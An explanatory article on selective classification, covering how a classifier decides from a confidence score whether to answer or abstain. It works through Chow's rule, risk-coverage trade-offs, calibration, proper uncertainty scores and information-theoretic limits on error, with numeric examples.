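# When a confidence score is enough to decide whether a model should answer

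## How does a model decide to abstain from a confidence score?

Selective classification is a form of machine learning in which a model may abstain, or decline to answer. For example, a classifier that reads medical scans can diagnose most of them and pass the rest to a radiologist. For each input, the system computes a single number, the confidence score, which should be high when the model's answer is likely to be right. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the system gives the answer. Otherwise, it abstains. Researchers also call selective classification "classification with a reject option", "selective prediction", or "learning to reject".

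A system that abstains can still keep its prediction. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which studies models that identify molecules from mass spectra, uses the same threshold rule but lets the system keep a withheld prediction as a lower-confidence candidate for an expert to examine.

### From character recognition to deep networks

Abstention goes back to machines that read print. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the reading of worn or noisy characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. The system was to minimise either an expected loss, with weights for the consequences of each decision, or the error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection. Both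 papers assume that the underlying probabilities are fully known.

Scores of this kind were in practical use well before deep learning. More than twenty-five organisations submitted confidence data with their readings of handwritten digits to a conference on character recognition systems for the United States census. Geist and Wilkinson (1992) used those submissions to relate error rate to rejection rate in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*.

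The modern vocabulary comes from *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, in which El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) adopted the term "selective classification" and studied the trade-off between the error rate and the share of inputs answered. They assumed an idealised setting in which labels contain no noise and some classifier in the available family is perfect. If the system must never err in this setting, the best rule is to abstain wherever the classifiers that fit the training data disagree. They remark that this rule does not come from thresholding a soft classification value, which was already the common heuristic.

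The heuristic carried over to deep networks all the same. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, put a threshold on the largest class probability of a trained image classifier. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee an error rate of 2% with probability 99.9% while answering almost 60% of the test images. (An answer counted as correct there if the true label was among the model's five top guesses.)

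### Coverage, selective risk and the choice of threshold

A selective classifier consists of a classifier f and a rule g that decides for each input x whether to answer or abstain. With a score R and a threshold t, the rule is to answer exactly when R(x) ≥ t. Two quantities describe the result:

- Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, P(R ≥ t).
- Selective risk is the error rate among the answered inputs, P(f(x) is wrong | R ≥ t).

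A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, ideally, selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies across its range. Some authors reverse the rule. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) has the model answer when the score is at or below the threshold, which is natural if the score measures uncertainty.

The designer still has to choose the threshold t. Work on learning to reject typically assigns a penalty to each rejection, as *Soft Dice Confidence* (2024) notes, while work on selective prediction sets a limit on either selective risk or coverage. A coverage target is easier to meet. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) describe the standard procedure in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, which is to compute the scores on held-out data and, for a target coverage of 60%, set the threshold at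 the 40th percentile. For a risk target, the designer needs labeled held-out data to estimate the error rate above each candidate threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv search through the candidates and compute an upper bound on the true risk for each, to avoid choosing a threshold that looks safe only because of a lucky sample.

### Where the score comes from

A neural classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1 and look like probabilities. Several confidence scores come directly from these numbers.

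Softmax confidence is the largest class probability, and the margin is the largest minus the second largest. Entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when all classes have equal probability, so its negative serves as the confidence score. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) trace the margin, computed on the logits, to a real application from 1990, apparently the earliest use of this type of score.

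These scores can rank the same pair of inputs differently. Take two outputs over three classes, with natural logarithms for the entropy:

| Class probabilities | Softmax confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

Softmax confidence ties them. By the margin the second is the safer answer, and by entropy the first is.

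A learned rejection score comes from a component trained to produce it. Pugnana and colleagues survey the main designs. One adds an "abstain" class to the classifier and uses 1 minus the probability of that class as the score. SelectiveNet adds a second output to the network, a number between 0 and 1, and trains it jointly with the classifier for a chosen coverage. ConfidNet trains another network to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the true class, since the true class is unknown at test time.

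The learned component can be very small. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) fits a single weighted sum of the logits for the whole vocabulary at the position where the model begins its answer. It sets the threshold so that the rule withholds none of the model's correct answers on the calibration data.

### Ten answers worked by hand

Suppose a classifier has answered ten questions and someone has marked the answers.

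| Score | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

With no abstention, four answers in ten are wrong. Three thresholds give the following results:

| Threshold | Answers given | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
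| 0.50 | 9 | 90% | 3 | 33% |
| 0.70 | 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 30% | 1 | 33% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 halves the selective risk. Raising it further to 0.90 doubles the risk, because the model then withholds three more right answers but still gives the wrong one it scored at 0.91. With ten answers this could easily be chance, but the same pattern appears on large datasets. Cattelan and Silva plot selective risk against coverage for an ImageNet classifier, EfficientNet-V2-XL. The risk never falls below 5%, and it rises at low coverage, where the model answers only its most confident cases.

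AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The wrong answer at 0.91 has two right answers above it, the one at 0.66 has five, and the ones at 0.52 and 0.41 have all six. So 2 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 19 pairs are correctly ordered, and the AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79. A score that ranks at random gets 0.5 on average, and one that puts every right answer above every wrong one gets 1. Cattelan and Silva point out that AUROC does not measure how accurate the classifier is. A model that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 99% of the time can have the same AUROC but very different selective risks.

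Squaring every score changes the top one to 0.96 and the bottom one to 0.17. A threshold of 0.49 then passes the same six answers that 0.70 did before. Coverage, selective risk and AUROC are unchanged, as they would be under any transformation that keeps the scores in order. Geifman and El-Yaniv rely on this when they use softmax confidence without claiming that it is a true probability, because they only need it to rank predictions.

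### Calibration

A score is calibrated when, among answers scored p, a fraction p are correct. For example, four in five answers scored 0.8 should be right. The original ten scores fail a simple check of calibration because they average 0.74, while only 60% of the answers are right. Calibrated scores must pass this check, but passing it doesn't prove that scores are calibrated. Squaring the scores lowers their average to 0.59, which is much closer to the actual accuracy, but changes none of the decisions.

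Conversely, a score can be perfectly calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. If all ten answers score 0.60 and six are right, calibration on this sample is perfect. But every pair is tied, so AUROC is 0.5 and a threshold can only accept every answer or none. Calibration matters for reading the score as a probability, or for setting a threshold at 0.9 and expecting at least nine in ten of the accepted answers to be right. Cattelan and Silva cite several earlier studies in which optimising for calibration made selective classification worse.

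Rescaling a confidence score doesn't change the order of the inputs, but calibration can make the ranking worse because some methods do more than rescale the score. Temperature scaling, a popular method, divides all the logits by a constant T before the softmax. This keeps the order of the classes within each input, but with three or more classes it can change how the inputs rank by confidence. For example, at T = 1, logits of (1, 0, −10) give a softmax confidence of 0.73, and logits of (1.5, 0, 0) give 0.69. At T = 0.5, the confidences are 0.88 and 0.91, so the second input now ranks higher.

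### Whether the model should have answered

So far, each answer has been marked right or wrong. In use, the model must also decide whether to answer, and whether it should answer can differ from whether its answer would be right. *HalluPrism* (Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, defines a safe-answer label for each input. The label is 1 if the model should answer under a reliability criterion the designer chooses, and 0 if it should not. If the criterion is that the answer be correct, the label is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

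Whether an answer is correct and whether the model should give it can differ when a question has no answer. VizWiz, one of the datasets that Prakash and colleagues use, contains real users' questions about photographs, and some of the photographs do not show what the question asks about. For example, a user might ask which soup is in a tin whose label is turned away from the camera. A model that guesses "tomato" may happen to be right, but under a criterion that requires support from the image, the safe-answer label is 0. The dataset also accepts "unanswerable" as a reply, so a benchmark can mark a model correct on a question for which it should not have named a soup. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) accordingly treats the correctness of an answer and the answerability of a question as separate in language models.

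The label can also be 1 for an answer that turns out wrong. A hospital might decide that the model should answer whenever its correctness probability, the true probability that its answer is correct given the whole input, is at least 95%. Up to one in twenty of the answers it should give will then be wrong.

### Three standards for a score

A confidence score can be "enough" in three different senses. It is useful if raising the threshold never lowers accuracy on the answered inputs. It is optimal if it ranks inputs by the probability that the model's answer is correct. It is error-free if it determines the safe-answer label for all inputs except a set with probability zero.

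The useful standard is the weakest of these. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition, which is that accuracy within any band of scores must not exceed accuracy above that band. The ten answers fail this condition because all three answers between 0.70 and 0.90 are right, but only two of the three above 0.90 are. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) calls essentially the same condition "rank-calibration" and notes that it is strictly weaker than ordinary calibration and depends only on the order of the scores. Even the constant score of 0.60 passes, since no threshold on it lowers accuracy.

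An optimal score is always useful, but a model that relies on one can still give wrong answers. Suppose the wrong answer scored at 0.91 was for an input that the classifier had a 0.95 probability of getting right. Then the error was bad luck, and an optimal score would also have ranked that input near the top.

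## When is one number provably enough?

If the classifier is fixed and the only choice is to answer or abstain, then once we know q(x), the probability that the classifier is correct on input x, no other information about x can improve the decision. For example, two X-rays with the same q have the same expected loss from answering, however different they look.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs c on every input. If the model answers x, it is wrong with probability 1 − q(x), so its expected cost is 1 − q(x). If it abstains, the cost is c. Answering costs no more than abstaining exactly when

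q(x) ≥ 1 − c.

Chow published this rule in 1970. It minimises the overall expected loss because a policy's expected loss is the average of its expected losses on the separate inputs, and the decision on one input does not affect the loss on another. Choosing the action with the lower expected loss on every input therefore gives the lowest average. Any policy that chooses the action with the higher expected loss on a set of inputs with positive probability has a higher average.

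Setting the cost of an error at 1 only sets the unit. If a radiologist's review costs £20 and a wrong diagnosis costs £400, then c = 0.05 and the model should answer when q is at least 0.95. Conversely, a hospital that insists on 95% implicitly treats a review as costing a twentieth as much as an error. If c is above 0.5, a classifier that always picks the more likely of two classes should never abstain, because it has at least a 50% chance of being right on every input.

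The argument holds even for a poor classifier, because q is the probability that this particular classifier is right, but it does require all errors to be equally bad. If they aren't, let ℓ(y, f(x)) be the loss from answering f(x) when the true class is y. The expected loss from answering x is the conditional risk, r(x) = Σ p(y | x) ℓ(y, f(x)), summed over the classes y, and the model should answer when r(x) ≤ c. One number is still enough to decide, but it is generally the risk r(x) rather than the probability of being correct.

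This example has equal costs and a classifier whose inputs fall into four groups. In each row, the last two columns describe a model that answers that group and every group above it.

| Group | Share of inputs | Correctness probability | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.98 | 40% | 2.0% |
| B | 30% | 0.90 | 70% | 5.4% |
| C | 20% | 0.80 | 90% | 8.7% |
| D | 10% | 0.50 | 100% | 12.8% |

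At c = 0.15, the model should answer groups A and B. The expected loss per input is then 0.083, with 0.038 from errors and 0.045 from abstentions. Answering group C as well would raise the loss to 0.093, and answering only group A would raise it to 0.098.

### Required coverage and permitted risk

Designers often cannot say what c is. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) point out in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that errors and abstentions may come in different physical units. A designer can avoid comparing the two by setting a minimum coverage and minimizing selective risk, or by setting a maximum selective risk and maximizing coverage. Franc and colleagues call these the bounded-abstention and bounded-improvement models, respectively, and credit both to Pietraszek (2005).

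For a required coverage, an optimal policy answers inputs in decreasing order of q until it reaches that coverage. If a policy instead answered some inputs with q = 0.80 and abstained on an equal share with q = 0.90, swapping the two groups would reduce errors without changing coverage. An optimal policy leaves no such swap available, so every input it answers has a q at least as high as every input it withholds, apart from a set with probability zero. Answering more inputs than required cannot lower the selective risk, because none of them has a higher q than any input already answered.

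The same order also gives the highest coverage when the selective risk must stay within a limit. The model answers inputs from the top of the ranking for as long as the selective risk stays within that limit. If another policy could answer more inputs within the limit, then by the exchange argument the top-ranked inputs at that policy's coverage would have a selective risk no higher than that policy's. They would also be within the limit, so the model would not have stopped where it did.

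A limit on selective risk applies to the average over all answered inputs, so the model may answer some inputs that are much riskier than the limit. Suppose the limit in the example is 6%. Group A makes up 40% of inputs and errs 2% of the time, four percentage points below the limit, so answering it leaves spare risk of 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016. Group B makes up 30% of inputs and is four points above the limit, so answering it uses 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.012 of that. Answering all of group C would use another 0.028, but only 0.004 remains, which is enough for a seventh of the group. The best policy therefore answers A, B and a seventh of C, which gives a coverage of 72.9% and a selective risk of exactly 6%.

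The last inputs answered are wrong 20% of the time, more than three times the permitted average. A designer who applied the 6% limit to each input separately would answer only group A. Coverage would fall to 40%, and selective risk would fall to 2%, well below the limit.

Franc and Prusa (2019), in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, proved that the problem with a permitted risk has the same class of optimal policies as Chow's problem, and gave the relation between the risk limit and the abstention cost. In the example, a 6% limit corresponds to c = 0.20, where answering group C and abstaining on it have the same cost. Franc and colleagues added the problem with a required coverage. They also showed that all three problems have an optimal solution that uses the Bayes classifier, which gives the answer with the lowest expected cost on each input, so a designer who is free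 to choose the classifier can choose it first. The ordering result still holds for an imperfect classifier that has already been trained.

### Randomising at ties

To answer only a seventh of group C, the model needs some way to choose among inputs with the same correctness probability. The same problem arises when the required coverage is 80%, because a threshold on q can give 70% or 90% coverage but nothing in between. If the model answers all of A and B and tosses a fair coin for each input in C, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 7.25%. Without the coin, the model would have to answer all of C to meet the requirement, which raises the risk to 8.7%.

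Chow's problem doesn't require a coin toss, because at a tie answering and abstaining have the same expected loss, so either is optimal. In the constrained problems, the share of tied inputs that the model answers matters, because answering too many breaks the risk limit and answering too few leaves coverage lower than it could be. The theorems restrict only the total probability of the tied inputs that the model answers, so a designer could instead answer those with odd file numbers and abstain on those with even ones, provided that this gives the right share. A coin toss works without any further information about the input.

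Franc and Prusa consider the effect of ties negligible in practice. When inputs vary continuously, the set that falls exactly on the threshold usually has little or no probability. The one important exception is when the input completely determines the right label. The classifier is then certain to be right on some inputs and certain to be wrong on the rest, so every q is 0 or 1 and each input belongs to one of two tied groups.

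### What the score has to preserve

For a single known cost c, a score is enough if some threshold separates the inputs with q above 1 − c from those with q below it, so the designer doesn't need q itself. Inputs exactly at 1 − c can fall on either side. Suppose a score gives groups A, B, C and D the values 0.7, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4. It wrongly ranks B above A and D above C, but at c = 0.15 a threshold of 0.5 still makes the optimal decision, which is to answer only A and B. A score with only two values could give the same decisions.

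If the penalty for abstaining, c, drops to 0.05, no threshold on this score gives the best policy. The model should now answer only group A, for an expected loss of 0.038. But any threshold low enough for the model to answer A also makes it answer B, and answering both has an expected loss of 0.053. The best policy with this score is to abstain on everything, for a loss of 0.05.

For a single threshold on the score to be optimal at every cost, the score must preserve the whole order:

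if q(x) > q(x′), then R(x) > R(x′).

This condition is sufficient because any threshold on q then splits the inputs in the same way as some threshold on R. It is also necessary, apart from exceptions with probability zero. Suppose some inputs have a higher q than others but an equal or lower R. If the cost c is such that 1 − c lies between the two values of q, the model should answer the first set and abstain on the second, but no threshold on R can do that. Franc and colleagues state the condition for scores that measure uncertainty, where the direction is reversed, and call a score that meets it a "proper uncertainty score".

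The condition allows inputs with equal q to have different scores, which can be convenient because the differences break ties and can replace the coin flip. It does not allow inputs with different q to share a score.

The right order alone doesn't determine the threshold. If R = q², the right threshold at c = 0.15 is 0.85², or about 0.72, but a designer who knows only the order can't work that out. Setting the threshold for a known c therefore requires marked answers, as it does for a risk limit, unless the score is already a trustworthy probability.

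There is another route to the same ordering, through a classical result in statistics. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) treats selective classification as a test between two hypotheses, that the answer is right and that it is wrong. The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the best test. Among all policies that withhold the same share of right answers, the one that lets through the fewest wrong answers thresholds the likelihood ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x). Here p_c is the density of inputs that the classifier gets right and p_w the density of those it gets wrong. If a is the classifier's overall accuracy, Bayes' theorem gives

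p_c(x)/p_w(x) = [q(x)/(1 − q(x))] × [(1 − a)/a].

The first factor rises with q and the second is the same for every input, so the likelihood ratio and the correctness probability rank inputs in the same order. In the example, the ratio is about 7.2 for group A, 1.3 for B, 0.59 for C and 0.15 for D.

An optimal score therefore also has the highest possible AUROC, because it lets through the fewest wrong answers at every rate of withheld right answers. That maximum can still be well below 1. It is about 0.80 for the four groups, because group A contains a few wrong answers and group D many right ones, and nothing in the input distinguishes these from the other answers in their group. Pugnana and colleagues describe a good confidence function as one that ranks inputs by the loss each answer actually incurs, but no function of the input can do that here. An AUROC of 0.80 could therefore come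 from a poor score on an easy problem or from the best possible ordering on a noisy one.

### When softmax confidence is optimal and entropy is not

If a classifier's outputs equal the true class probabilities for every input, and it answers with the most probable class, then its softmax confidence equals q, the probability that the answer is right. Franc and colleagues give this as an example of a proper score. Softmax confidence would also be optimal if it were any strictly increasing function of q, so the outputs don't have to equal the true probabilities.

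Calibration is not enough, since even a constant score can be calibrated. Franc and Prusa cite work from 2000 showing that errors in the estimated probabilities can make a single threshold suboptimal. That work proposed a separate threshold for each class.

Entropy can rank inputs wrongly even when every output is exactly right. Compare two outputs over three classes:

| True class probabilities | Correctness probability | Entropy (natural logarithms) |
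|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.55, 0.45, 0 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The first answer is more likely to be right but has higher entropy, so an entropy-based rule ranks it as less certain. At c = 0.42 the model should answer the first input and abstain on the second, a decision that no entropy threshold can produce.

The disagreement arises because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. That division is irrelevant to the decision if all wrong answers are equally bad, but its effect on entropy can be large when there are many classes. Suppose the top class out of 1,000 has probability 0.90 and the other 999 share the remaining 0.10 equally. The entropy is 1.02, compared with 0.69 for an even split between two classes. Ranking by entropy therefore places the even split above the answer with a 0.90 probability of being right.

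With two classes, the larger probability determines the smaller one. As the larger probability rises from 0.5 to 1, entropy falls steadily from 0.69 to zero. Entropy, softmax confidence and the margin therefore rank predictions in the same order.

Entropy is the right number for a different loss. Suppose the model reports its whole distribution, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true class. If the reported distribution is the true one, the expected loss is exactly the entropy, so a threshold on entropy is optimal.

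### Learning the order from marked answers

The theorems assume q is known, but it almost never is. Franc and his co-authors therefore also asked whether a model could learn a proper score from answers marked right or wrong. The simplest method, regression, marks each wrong answer 1 and each right answer 0, then trains a function of the input to predict the mark with the least squared error. The function with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional probability of an error, 1 − q(x), which is a proper uncertainty score.

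The decision requires only a ranking, so their other method targets the ranking directly. Each wrong answer receives a penalty equal to the number of answers, itself included, whose confidence is no higher than its own, so more confident errors receive larger penalties. In the earlier example of ten marked answers, the wrong ones rank third, seventh, ninth and tenth by confidence. Their penalties are 8, 4, 2 and 1, totaling 15. The loss is this total divided by the square of the number of answers, or 0.15. Moving all four errors to the bottom of the ranking would reduce it to 0.10.

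Franc and colleagues call this the SELE loss, for "selective classifier learning", and relate it to the area under the risk-coverage curve. On a sample, that area is the average of the selective risks when the model answers only its most confident input, its two most confident, and so on up to all of them. It estimates the expected selective risk if the coverage target is drawn at random. When no scores tie, the area is at least the SELE loss and less than twice the SELE loss. For the ten answers, the area is 0.22, which is between the loss of 0.15 and twice the loss, 0.30. The loss jumps whenever two inputs swap places in the confidence ranking, so for training Franc and colleagues replace the jump with a smooth logistic curve.

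They prove that both methods recover a proper score if the true distribution is known, the candidate functions include a proper score, and training finds the exact minimum. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. They also trained linear scores on top of existing predictors, including logistic regression and support vector machines. The scores trained with the SELE loss consistently outperformed common baselines. They meant the comparison as a proof of concept, but it shows that the ordering can be improved without retraining the classifier.

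### The weaker condition for a useful score

A score can fall short of the optimal order and still meet the condition that Doku gives for a useful score. To state it precisely, take any two thresholds a < b and let the band [a, b) contain the inputs with scores of at least a but below b. Whenever there are inputs both in the band and above it,

accuracy in [a, b) ≤ accuracy at scores of b or more.

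The band excludes its upper end so that each input falls either in the band or above it. The inputs answered at threshold a are those in the band together with those answered at threshold b, so accuracy at a is a weighted average of accuracy in the band and accuracy at b. Raising the threshold from a to b therefore lowers accuracy if and only if the band is more accurate than the inputs above it.

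Any score that ranks inputs by correctness probability, q, meets this condition, even if it gives some inputs with different values of q the same score, provided it never reverses their order. Doku notes that the converse fails, but the example involves only a set of inputs with probability zero. A score can misplace far more inputs and still meet the condition. Suppose a score ranks four groups in the order A, C, B, D, which puts the 20% of inputs with q = 0.80 ahead of the 30% with q = 0.90. As the threshold rises, accuracy goes from 87.2% on all inputs to 91.3% on A, C and B, 92% on A and C, and 98% on A alone. Accuracy never falls, so the score is useful even though it misplaces half of all inputs.

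At 60% coverage, the mistake still raises the selective risk from 4.7% to 8%, because the score has the model answer groups A and C instead of the optimal choice, A and two thirds of B. So a risk-coverage curve that improves steadily as coverage falls does not show that the ordering is the best available.

To check the condition on held-out data, Doku recommends dividing the scores into zones and looking for inversions, where a higher zone is less accurate than a lower one. Comparing neighbouring zones is stricter than the theorem, which compares each band with everything above it. The order A, C, B, D fails the neighbour test because C is less accurate than B, even though no threshold on that score reduces accuracy. Wide zones can make the test too lenient, because averaging over a zone hides any inversions inside it.

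## Why must an error-free score already determine the decision?

Even with an optimal score, the model will sometimes answer when it should have abstained, or abstain when it should have answered. Prakash and colleagues show in Theorem 2, in the theory appendix, that a score can rule out every such mistake only if the safe-answer label is a function of the score.

### The theorem and its proof

Let X be everything about one case. For a question about a photograph, that means the photograph, the question and the model's answer. Let Y be the safe-answer label and R = r(X) the score. A rule h takes only R as input and returns 1 for "answer" or 0 for "abstain". The rule errs whenever h(R) differs from Y. Needless abstentions count as errors, as bad answers do, because otherwise a rule that always abstained would never err.

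The theorem states that an error-free rule exists if and only if Y is measurable with respect to R, which means that the score determines the label. Ignoring a set of inputs with probability zero, no input labeled 0 has the same score as an input labeled 1.

If Y is measurable with respect to R, then some function h satisfies h(R) = Y with probability one, and using h as the rule gives no errors. Conversely, if some rule h gives no errors, then h(R) = Y with probability one, so the label is a function of the score.

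The claim that an error-free score must already determine the decision is close to a restatement of what "error-free" means. It is still useful because it replaces a question about every possible rule with a question about the score alone. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.9 to many photographs of soup tins, only some of which show the label. A designer who knows this doesn't need to try different thresholds or more elaborate rules, because every rule based on the score treats these photographs alike.

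The rule h need not be a threshold. Suppose the score is a photograph's brightness, and the model should answer unless the photograph is too dark or too washed out. Brightness then determines the label, but the safe inputs lie in the middle of the range, so no single threshold separates them from the rest. The designer can fix this by using h(R) as the new score, since it is 1 for safe inputs and 0 for all others.

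### Mixed regions and mixed score values

The theorem's second clause is wrong as stated. Prakash and colleagues claim that if a region B of score values has positive probability, and both labels occur in B with positive probability, then every rule based on R must make errors on B.

As a counterexample, let R be uniform on [0, 1] and let the label be 1 exactly when R is at least 0.5. The region [0, 1] contains both labels, each with probability one half, yet the rule "answer when R ≥ 0.5" never errs. The full range of scores contains both labels whenever the right decision varies between inputs. Taken literally, the clause would therefore rule out error-free scores in all such cases, which contradicts the first half of the theorem.

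The proof wrongly assumes that the rule must make one decision for the whole region. This holds for some regions, such as the one above a threshold when the rule answers everything there. If both labels occur in that region, this rule makes errors, but another rule may divide the region differently and make none.

The condition has to hold at single score values. Let p(r) be the probability that the label is 1 among inputs with score r. Every rule based on R makes errors if and only if p(R) lies strictly between 0 and 1 with positive probability. Prakash and colleagues use the right form in Proposition 1 of the same appendix, which asks whether a confidence score can identify the cause of a failure. There they take the most likely cause at each score value and average the probability that it is wrong. The same method gives a correct second clause for Theorem 2: every rule errs on B if

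E[min(p(R), 1 − p(R)) | R ∈ B] > 0.

In the counterexample, p(r) is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from there up, so this average is zero.

The correction makes the theorem harder to apply to data. When scores vary continuously, almost every held-out input has a unique score, so nobody can observe p(r) at a single value. A tester has to pool nearby scores, and finding both labels in a pool may only mean that the pool was too wide.

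### The least error that a score allows

The corrected condition also gives the size of the unavoidable error. Among inputs with score r, a rule that answers errs with probability 1 − p(r), and a rule that abstains errs with probability p(r). The best rule picks the smaller of the two at each score value, so the least possible error is

E[min(p(R), 1 − p(R))].

Suppose a score takes three values and the label is 1 when the model's answer is correct.

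| Score | Share of inputs | P(label = 1) | Best decision | Error contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.95 | Answer | 0.025 |
| Middle | 30% | 0.60 | Answer | 0.120 |
| Low | 20% | 0.10 | Abstain | 0.020 |

The lowest possible error is 0.165, so even the best rule makes the wrong decision on about one input in six. Most of those errors come from the middle value, where the score is a weak guide to the right decision.

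A designer may still find this score good enough. If the model answers only at the high value, it has a selective risk of 5% at 50% coverage. The rule with the least error has a selective risk of about 18% at 80% coverage. Abstaining on the middle value raises the share of wrong decisions from 16.5% to 22.5%, because the model withholds more right answers than wrong ones there. A hospital that can send those cases to a radiologist may accept this in return for the lower selective risk. The theorem is about removing both kinds of error at once, and a limit on selective risk requires much less than that.

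### The same limit in bits

Information theory measures how much a score leaves undecided. The entropy of a yes-or-no label with probability p, in bits, is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The binary entropy h(p) reaches its maximum of one bit at p = 0.5. Here it measures the entropy of the safe-answer label, not the entropy of the classifier's output, which some systems use as a score. Averaging h(p(R)) over the scores gives the conditional entropy H(Y | R). Xie notes in *Lecture 4*, slides for an information theory course at Duke University, that one variable can be estimated from another without error if and only if its conditional entropy given the other is zero.

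In the example, the label's entropy is 0.29, 0.97 and 0.47 bits at the high, middle and low scores. Weighted by the share of inputs at each score, the average is about 0.53 bits. Without the score, the label is 1 with probability 0.675 and its entropy is 0.91 bits. The score therefore removes about 0.38 bits of uncertainty, which is the mutual information I(Y; R), but more than half of the original uncertainty remains.

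Fano's inequality turns the remaining entropy into a lower bound on error. *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012) dates Fano's original proposal to 1952 and its formal publication to 1961. For a message with m possible values and an error probability P, *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) gives it as

H(Y | R) ≤ h(P) + P log₂(m − 1).

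With a yes-or-no label, m is 2 and the last term is zero, so h(P) ≥ H(Y | R). Since h(0.12) is about 0.53, no rule based on the example score can have an error below about 0.12.

The actual minimum is 0.165. Fano's bound is lower because it uses only the average entropy, which can be the same for different patterns of error. The function h is concave, so the average entropy over score values is at most the entropy of the average error. The two are equal when the best rule has the same error rate at every score value, but here the rates are 5%, 40% and 10%.

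Xie lists a simpler version of the inequality as a corollary. It replaces h(P) with its maximum of one bit, giving P ≥ (H(Y | R) − 1)/log₂ m. This version is useless for this problem because a yes-or-no label never has more than one bit of entropy, so the bound is never above zero.

Conditional entropy also gives an upper bound on the least error. Because h is concave, h(p) is at least twice the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the least error is at most half the conditional entropy, or 0.26 in the example. *Analytical Bounds* names Kovalevskij as possibly the first to derive such an upper bound, in 1965, and several others did so independently by 1970. Knowing that the conditional entropy is 0.53 bits is therefore enough to conclude that the best rule errs on between 12% and 26% of inputs.

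### Why further processing of the score cannot help

If a score leaves too much undecided, a designer might try to recalibrate it or feed it into a second network. The data-processing inequality shows why neither can recover what is missing. For any Z that depends on the case only through R,

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; X).

If two photographs have the same score, any function of that score gives them the same output. To tell them apart, the system has to go back to the photographs or obtain new evidence. Temperature scaling is consistent with this. It can change how inputs rank by softmax confidence because it uses all the logits, which contain more information than the largest class probability alone.

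The uncertainty that remains after seeing the score has two parts:

H(Y | R) = H(Y | X) + I(Y; X | R).

The first term is the uncertainty about the label that remains even with the full input. The second is the information about the label that the system lost when it reduced the input to a score. In statistics, R is a "sufficient" statistic for the label when the second term is zero, because the rest of the input then adds no information about the label. Prakash and colleagues use "sufficient" more strictly, requiring both terms to be zero.

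The second term is always zero if the score is the probability that the label is 1 given the whole input. If the criterion is a correct answer, this is the correctness probability q(x). An optimal score also loses no information about q, because inputs with the same optimal score have the same q, except on a set of probability zero. It may still be far from error-free, because the first term depends on the problem and no choice of score can reduce it.

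### What a calibrated score can hide

Calibration doesn't make a score sufficient in either sense. Suppose a model is certain to be right on half of the inputs that score 0.8 and has a 0.6 probability of being right on the other half. The average is 0.8, as calibration requires, but the score doesn't distinguish the two halves.

Now suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.3 for an abstention. By Chow's rule, the model should answer when its probability of being correct is at least 0.7. Using only the score, it answers all of these inputs, for an average penalty of 0.20. With full knowledge of the input, it would answer the certain half with no penalty and abstain on the other half with a penalty of 0.3 each, for an average of 0.15. Relying on the coarse score therefore adds 0.05 to the average penalty.

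How much the missing information is worth depends on the cost of abstaining:

| Cost of abstaining | Cost with the score | Cost with the full input | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

At 0.10, a model using only the score abstains on everything, including the half it would certainly answer correctly. The loss peaks at 0.20, where answering and abstaining look equally good based on the score alone. At 0.40 or more, answering is at least as good as abstaining for both halves, so telling them apart does not improve the decision.

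*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a medical version. A calibrated classifier assigns a group of people a cancer risk of 0.6, and 60% of them have cancer. The group could still consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. The paper also constructs a calibrated classifier that has the best possible accuracy, although its scores differ from the true probabilities on every input. It achieves this accuracy because each score is on the same side of the decision threshold as the true probability. The extra cost in the last row of the table is zero for the same reason.

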